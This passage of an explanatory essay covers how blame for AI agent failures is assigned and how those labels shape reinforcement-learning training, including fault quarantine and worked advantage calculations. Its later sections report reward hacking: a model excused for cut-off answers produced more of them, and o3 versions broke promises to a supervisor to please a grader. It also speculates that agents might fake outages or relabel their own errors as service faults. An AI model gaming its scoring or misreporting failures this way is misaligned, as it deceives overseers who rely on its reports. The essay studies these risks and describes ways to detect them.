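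When participants saw both cases side by side, about 80% rated the two farmers as equally negligent. Most people evidently do not think the outcome should affect this judgment, although it does when they see only one case. The comparison has to be direct, because Baron and Hershey's first group also saw both versions of each case, but with other cases in between, and still showed a clear bias. A developer can therefore show reviewers a failed migration next to several successful ones in which the agent had the same information and also skipped the backup.

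Describing the other outcome as a possibility nearly removed the effect of hindsight on judgments of negligence. The warning in the drawbridge trial may have failed because it left jurors to imagine the alternatives for themselves.

The expert's estimate of the risk did the most to reduce the outcome's effect on blame. Kneer and Skoczen conclude that it cancels hindsight bias, which slightly overstates the result. The remaining effect on negligence was not statistically significant, but with 169 participants a small effect could easily have gone undetected. Participants also still blamed the farmer more after a flood, even when given the same estimate. The remedy also depends on the estimate being accurate, so the expert should make it without knowing the outcome.

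These remedies worked on people judging other people in invented stories, but the experiments did not test them on engineers judging agents or on language models. A developer could find out whether they also work in these cases by repeating the test with swapped endings, with and without each remedy.

Hiding the outcome should be the most effective remedy, and the gap between planners and jurors in the drawbridge study indirectly supports this. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so jurors would judge the defendant's conduct before hearing about the harm. They doubt it is practical, because jurors would probably guess that an accident had happened.

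It is much easier to hide the outcome of an agent's run, because a developer can cut the trajectory at any step and mix failed runs with successful ones. One reviewer could judge the agent's decision to skip the backup using only the record up to that point, then see the first error message and judge the agent's response. A second reviewer would assess the damage. The first reviewer needs to know how much the owner could have lost, because the verdict depends on it, but doesn't need to know the actual loss.

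The first reviewer should record a verdict before learning the outcome. The developer could then allow a change only if the reviewer cites a fact that was available to the agent beforehand, such as a maintenance notice. Learning of an outage could still prompt someone to look for the old status page, but the outage alone would not justify changing the verdict.

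## What blame labels do to later training

Once investigators have classified a failure as a misjudgment or a shock, the engineers who retrain the agent can act on that verdict. They usually do this by setting rules for how the training software scores or excludes each attempt, rather than by giving it the labels themselves. The software then applies those rules to thousands of attempts that nobody reads. As well as misleading readers of the postmortem, a mistaken verdict used in training changes how the next version of the agent behaves.

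### Group-relative training

Many developers train agents with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt, or rollout, gets a score, often 1 if the result passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The software then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

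As in other reinforcement learning, a positive advantage makes a rollout's actions more likely in future. The group mean is the baseline, so developers don't have to train a second network to estimate one. If every rollout gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

A label for a whole rollout is crude even when it is right, because every action in the rollout gets the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, notes that a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

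### Fault quarantine

Some rollouts fail because the training system breaks down. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. Each training step ran 90 tasks 32 times each, for 2,880 rollouts, and server processes sometimes died partway through. With a pass-or-fail score, a dead server and a wrong answer both produce a 0.

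Their remedy, fault quarantine, drops a rollout from training if the software that runs the environment reports the fault as its own. Any fault the agent caused counts as an ordinary failure.

| Scored 0 as the agent's failure | Dropped from training |
|---|---|
| The agent writes an infinite loop and runs out of turns | A server process crashes or stops responding |
| The agent's own code uses up its memory | The system kills a process because another rollout used up the memory |
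| The agent's requests corrupt only its own data | Corruption spreads from one rollout to another |

Running out of memory appears in both columns because its classification depends on who used the memory. This applies the strict definition of an exogenous event.

The software drops these rollouts before it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation. If it dropped them afterward, their false zeros would still pull down the mean, and the remaining rollouts would look better than they were.

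The first of Pu and colleagues' three caveats is that the attribution is a rule of thumb. Blaming the server for a fault the agent caused makes the group look more successful than it was, while blaming the agent for a server fault counts a good rollout as a failure. They know of no exact way to tell agent faults from server faults when an agent can run any code inside the environment.

Second, they did not record how many rollouts they dropped, so they cannot report the rate. They also did not retrain the agent with every dropped rollout scored as a failure, which would have put an upper limit on the effect of dropping them.

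The third is that repairing the environment helped a great deal, but nobody knows how much of the gain came from quarantine. Earlier runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed, while comparable runs reached 73–74% after the environment was stable. Quarantine was only one of the repairs, which also included memory limits, automatic replacement of faulty processes and better isolation between rollouts. The agent may have improved because it got fewer false zeros, or because more of its attempts ran to the end in a working environment.

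### Punishing the agent for a server fault

Suppose all eight rollouts of a task are correct, but the server kills two of them before the tests run, so they score 0. The group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two interrupted rollouts get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58. Training then discourages two correct solutions and encourages six that were no better. If the two interrupted rollouts are quarantined, the remaining six all score 1, so every advantage is zero and the agent doesn't change.

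This kind of error can get worse as the agent improves. If the only zero in a group of 32 rollouts is false, that rollout gets an advantage of −5.57 and the others get +0.18 each. In the AppWorld training, the average score eventually passed 0.99, so most groups no longer contained a real failure. A few unnoticed server faults could then supply much of the remaining training signal.

False penalties mostly cancel out over many rollouts if the faults occur at random and so affect good and bad actions alike, but not if some kinds of behaviour encounter more faults than others. For example, a server with a 0.5% chance of failing at each turn will interrupt about 10% of 20-turn rollouts but 22% of 50-turn ones. An agent penalised for these interruptions will learn to finish quickly, possibly by skipping checks and backups.

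*Singularity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can build and train other agents, includes a case of false blame. The model MiniMax M3, using the coding tool Codex, built a training system whose components registered under one identity but reported another. Health checks therefore cancelled 224 of its 455 trials. The system then trained on 72 trajectories, 26 of which were cancelled trials with a score of zero. The resulting agent solved 9 of 100 software tasks, compared with 33 for the untrained model.

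False blame was probably not the main reason for this collapse. The system also left tool outputs out of the training text, and nearly all its samples came from the untrained model. In 74 of the 100 tests, the new agent at least once wrote until it hit the output limit without calling a tool. Any of these faults could have caused that.

### Excusing the agent's own fault

The opposite mistake is harder to notice because the training statistics can look healthy. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, two give wrong answers, and two crash because of the agent's own code. The table shows the advantages under four ways of treating the crashes.

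| Treatment of the crashes | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Drop them before scoring | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Include them in the mean, then ignore them | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Score them −0.2 | +0.99 | −0.81 | −1.17 |

If the software drops crashed runs, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.41 and a crash gets no penalty. Two-thirds of the remaining runs succeed. Once the agent's chance of finishing correctly falls below that rate, continuing has a negative expected advantage, so crashing becomes the better option.

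The last row shows the rule Pu and colleagues used to train a smaller model to repair software. A crash, a timeout or a missing patch scored −0.2, while a patch that failed its tests scored 0. This removes the advantage of crashing, but it also makes each mistaken attribution worse, because a server fault blamed on the agent now scores lower than a wrong answer.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which a false excuse changed a model's behaviour. The excuse concerned answers that exceeded a length limit of about 8,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word). In one of the team's training runs, about 40% of answers hit the limit at first. An answer that the software cuts off scores 0 even if its reasoning was on the right track, which seems unfair, so the researchers tried dropping these answers before scoring. Overall accuracy is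 the product of two numbers:

overall accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy of finished answers

With the cut-off answers dropped, the accuracy of finished answers kept rising, as the researchers had hoped. But the model exceeded the token limit more and more often, and its overall accuracy in training fell. They regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model improves its score without doing what its developers wanted. Including the cut-off answers in the mean but otherwise ignoring them had an intermediate effect. The researchers went back to scoring them 0, which shortened the answers and did no harm later. When they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, all the versions did equally well.

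Other researchers have had better results from dropping long answers. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found substantial benefits with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 20,000, however, models trained this way tended to write longer answers than those that weren't. The two papers reached different conclusions about whether the technique is useful, but both found that excusing long answers can lead to more of them.

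Developers can sometimes avoid choosing between blaming and excusing the agent by resuming the interrupted rollout. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system that saves the environment's files and running programs at the same point as the model's context, so that the agent's memory matches its surroundings when it resumes. An agent gains nothing from a crash if it has to continue from where it left off. The system handles only faults it detects and can't undo changes the agent has made to outside services.

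### Shocks that belong to the task

Quarantine is right for faults that exist only in training, such as another rollout using up a training server's memory. But a customer's agent may well face a cloud outage, so agents have to learn to handle outages. Before dropping a rollout, developers should ask whether the agent could face the same event in use.

The same error message can come from the training setup or from a problem the agent will also face in real use. A search service may time out because the training system is sending it thousands of requests at once, which no customer would do. It may also time out because it is unreliable, in which case the agent needs to learn to retry or look elsewhere.

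In version A of the migration case, dropping every rollout with an outage would teach the agent to stop taking backups. Outages are the only reason to take a backup, and without them skipping scores 0 while backing up scores −1. Statisticians call this kind of selective removal censoring. The dropped rollouts together contain all the evidence about the risk, even though each may look like bad luck when judged individually.

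Keeping the raw outcomes solves this problem but makes learning slow. In version A, skipping is worse than backing up by 1 on average, while the results of skipping have a standard deviation of 14. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

((1.96 + 0.84) × 14 / 1)² ≈ 1,500

rollouts in which the agent skips the backup. That is feasible for one decision in a cheap simulator, since the AppWorld training used nearly twice as many rollouts in every step. Teaching the agent to look at the status page is much harder. Reading the page saves only 0.05 per migration on average, and detecting that difference takes about 90,000 rollouts with each habit.

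Raw outcomes also mislead the agent if the software divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the rollouts in each group skip the backup, and an outage hits either the whole group or none of it. In a group without an outage, skipping scores 0 and backing up scores −1, which become advantages of +1 and −1. In a group with an outage, the scores are −100 and −1, but the advantages are again 1 in size, now −1 for skipping and +1 for backing up. Over many groups, the average advantage of skipping is

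0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = +0.96

so the agent learns to skip the backup in version A, although no rollout is missing and every score is accurate. The division gives a loss of 100 no more weight than a saving of 1. If outages hit rollouts independently in groups of eight, the average advantage of skipping is still about +0.89.

Subtracting the mean without dividing gives the correct average, −0.5. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this simpler formula, though its tasks have only pass-or-fail scores. A pass-or-fail score would cause a different problem in the migration case. It would leave out the cost of a backup, so the agent would learn to take one in version B as well.

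A developer who knows the risk can avoid both the noise and the censoring by subtracting the chance term, as with the poker results, so that each score reflects only the expected loss from the decision. But the method depends entirely on the probability the developer uses. If the developer puts the risk in version A at 0.5%, skipping the backup scores −0.5 instead of −2. Since backing up scores −1, every rollout then wrongly trains the agent to skip. More training reinforces this error instead of averaging it out as it would noise.

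Scoring the decision this way also doesn't teach the agent what to do during an outage, so the simulator still needs to include some outages. It can include them much more often than they really happen and give those rollouts less weight to compensate. For example, if half the rollouts in version A have an outage, each of these should count as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a rollout, and each of the others as 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The average score for skipping is still −2, but the standard deviation falls from 14 to 2, so about 30 rollouts estimate the average as precisely as 1,500 did. The agent also gets far more practice at noticing an outage and limiting the damage.

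### Training with unreliable tools

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how many shocks an agent can tolerate in training. The 3-billion-parameter agent planned trips by looking up flights, hotels, restaurants and so on. During training, between 0 and 10% of tool calls, chosen at random, returned a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers kept these rollouts and scored them like any others.

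The trained agents did about equally well with failure rates of up to 5%. At 10%, the agent learned more slowly and less steadily, and it succeeded noticeably less often in the final test. Wu and colleagues explain that frequent failures stopped the agent from completing good plans, so it had too few successes to learn from. These rates apply to each tool call, so the chance of at least one failure in a rollout is higher. With nine calls, about the average for the example plans that the agent first learned from, that chance is 37% at the 5% rate and 61% at the 10% rate.

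A moderate number of shocks therefore seems to do little harm, which weakens the case for removing them. But the final test had no tool failures, so it could not show whether training with unreliable tools made agents better at coping with outages. The researchers also didn't try dropping the affected rollouts, so the results don't show whether quarantine would have helped at 10%.

### Errors inside successful rollouts

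Judging a run by its outcome can hide mistakes in successful runs, as well as good judgment in runs that fail because of an outage. If an agent makes a faulty tool call, corrects it and gets the right answer, training rewards the faulty call along with the rest. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports the consequence for models that solve problems by writing code. In rollouts that ended with a correct answer, the share of tool calls with errors fell at first and then levelled off at about 15% for one model and 10% for another.

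One solution is to rewrite the record. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) lets the agent try up to three times to correct code that fails to run. If a correction works, it replaces the failed code in the record, as though the agent had got it right the first time. The program keeps the agent's original reasoning if the old and new code are similar, but replaces it if they are very different, because the old reasoning would no longer match the code.

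Xu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training of the same 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by 6 and 8 points on two years of a mathematics competition, by 3 points on science questions and by 5 on a collection of programming problems, though by only 0.2 points on one subset of those problems. They also tried using the discarded code as explicit examples of what not to do, but this brought no improvement beyond that from correcting the mistakes.

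An agent that never trains on errors may lose the ability to recover from them, so the researchers left 30% of the rollouts unchanged for a larger model. The same concern applies to shocks. If a brief outage makes a call fail and the retry works, the program would replace the failed call with an identical one that succeeded. The training data would then show neither the outage nor the agent's sensible decision to retry.

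*The Cost of Failure* (2026) proposes a second advantage that compares how cleanly the rollouts in a group ran. The software computes it from tool and environment replies, without a human or model labeling the steps. This advantage still separates the rollouts when they all succeed or all fail. But a reply that reports an error doesn't always show whether the agent caused it. If the software counts timeouts along with malformed requests, an outage will lower the agent's score even if its request was correct.

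*OpenSearch-VL* (2026) takes a middle course in training agents that search the web. It ignores the rest of a rollout after a fatal tool error and does not penalize the valid steps before the error. This is sensible if the steps before the error were sound. In version A of the migration case, however, the agent made its mistake before the outage, when it skipped the backup, so such a rule could protect the decision that training should discourage.

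### Testing a label before using it

When a model judges which step was decisive, it is often wrong, and a developer may not want its opinion to set a score. Jung and colleagues use the judge only to suggest where to look. It compares the successful and failed rollouts of a task and picks a short run of steps in a successful one that may have made the difference. The software then restores the environment to the moments just before and just after those steps, and lets the agent continue several times from each:

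extra credit = success rate from after the steps − success rate from before them

If the difference is positive, the method adds a share of it to the ordinary advantage of those steps; otherwise it adds nothing. A wrong suggestion therefore mostly wastes computing time instead of training the agent to repeat the wrong thing. Across household, shopping and search tasks, the method beat ordinary group-relative training by 10% for a 2-billion-parameter model and by 7% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

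The method only adds credit to good steps in successful rollouts, so it never penalizes a misjudgment. Because the software ignores negative differences but keeps positive ones, steps that have no effect will sometimes get credit by chance. In the migration case, taking a backup raises the success rate by at most two percentage points, and detecting so small a difference would take hundreds or thousands of continuations.

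Restoring the environment is still better than relying on the log. Zhang proves that a text log can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent takes a backup in half its runs, for a reason the log doesn't record, and every run succeeds. Perhaps the backups prevented failures in those runs, or perhaps they would have caused failures in the others. The log is equally consistent with both possibilities, so no analysis of it can distinguish them, but restoring the same state and trying both actions can.

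### Turning a diagnosis into instructions

Developers can also use a diagnosis to rewrite an agent's instructions without changing the model. The program Trace2Skill uses an agent's past runs to improve a written guide that the agent consults on later tasks. Deng and colleagues replaced the part of Trace2Skill that analyses failed runs with their own method, DeFA. They improved the guides using 100 spreadsheet tasks and tested them on another 100, with two models and two kinds of starting guide, one written by people and one by a model.

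DeFA's diagnoses raised accuracy in all four combinations, by an average of 9 points. The gains ranged from 6 points to 15 (from 63% to 78%). With only 100 test tasks, a 6-point gain could be luck, but four gains in the same direction are fairly good evidence that better diagnoses help. DeFA often picks the wrong error category on the benchmark designed to test it, but perhaps its written explanations can be useful even when the category is wrong.

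The experiment does not show that the same diagnoses would work as training scores. It also reveals little about shocks, since outages have almost no effect on editing a spreadsheet. But when blame may be mistaken, written instructions are easier to correct than the effects of retraining. An engineer who finds the rule "always take a backup before a migration" in a guide can see that it is too strict for version B and change it. The same habit would be much harder to find and remove in a model's weights.

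### Whether agents could learn to make excuses

If training excuses some failures, an agent might learn to make its other failures look like the excused ones. Nobody has yet shown an agent inventing an outage to avoid a penalty. The concern is based on two results and some inference.

In the Skywork experiment, cut-off answers became more common once they no longer counted as failures. The model didn't need to understand how the scoring worked for this to happen. Cut-off answers earned no reward, but avoiding the penalty for wrong answers was enough to make them more common.

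The second comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

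| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This dependence also grew during training in some of the other tests. It was also stronger in an open model trained to cheat on tests. Changing the grader's supposed preferences shifted that model's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

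Such a model adapts to what its grader rewards, so it would presumably also exploit a rule that excuses some failures. It might use so much shared memory that the server crashes and reports the crash as its own fault, a misattribution that Pu and colleagues say they can't rule out. If a language model labels the failures, the agent might describe its own mistake as a service problem. It might also avoid opening pages that could contain a warning, so that none appears in the trajectory.

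This might not happen soon. Højmark and colleagues studied models without safety training and taught them about the grader directly. An agent in ordinary training would have to discover the rule by trial and error, which is difficult if the software drops only a few rollouts. The risk is greater when the agent can trigger the excuse easily and often, as it could with the length limit.

Developers can make excuses harder to exploit. They can decide whether to drop a rollout from the server's records, not from anything the agent wrote. They can also track the share of rollouts dropped at every step, since a rise with no change in the servers would suggest that the agent is causing the faults. A more direct test is to restore a sample of dropped rollouts to just before the fault and let the agent finish them. If the faults were independent of the agent, these rollouts should succeed about as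 often as others that had reached the same stage of the same tasks. If they succeed much less often, the faults are occurring mainly when the agent is already failing, and the agent is probably causing at least some of them.
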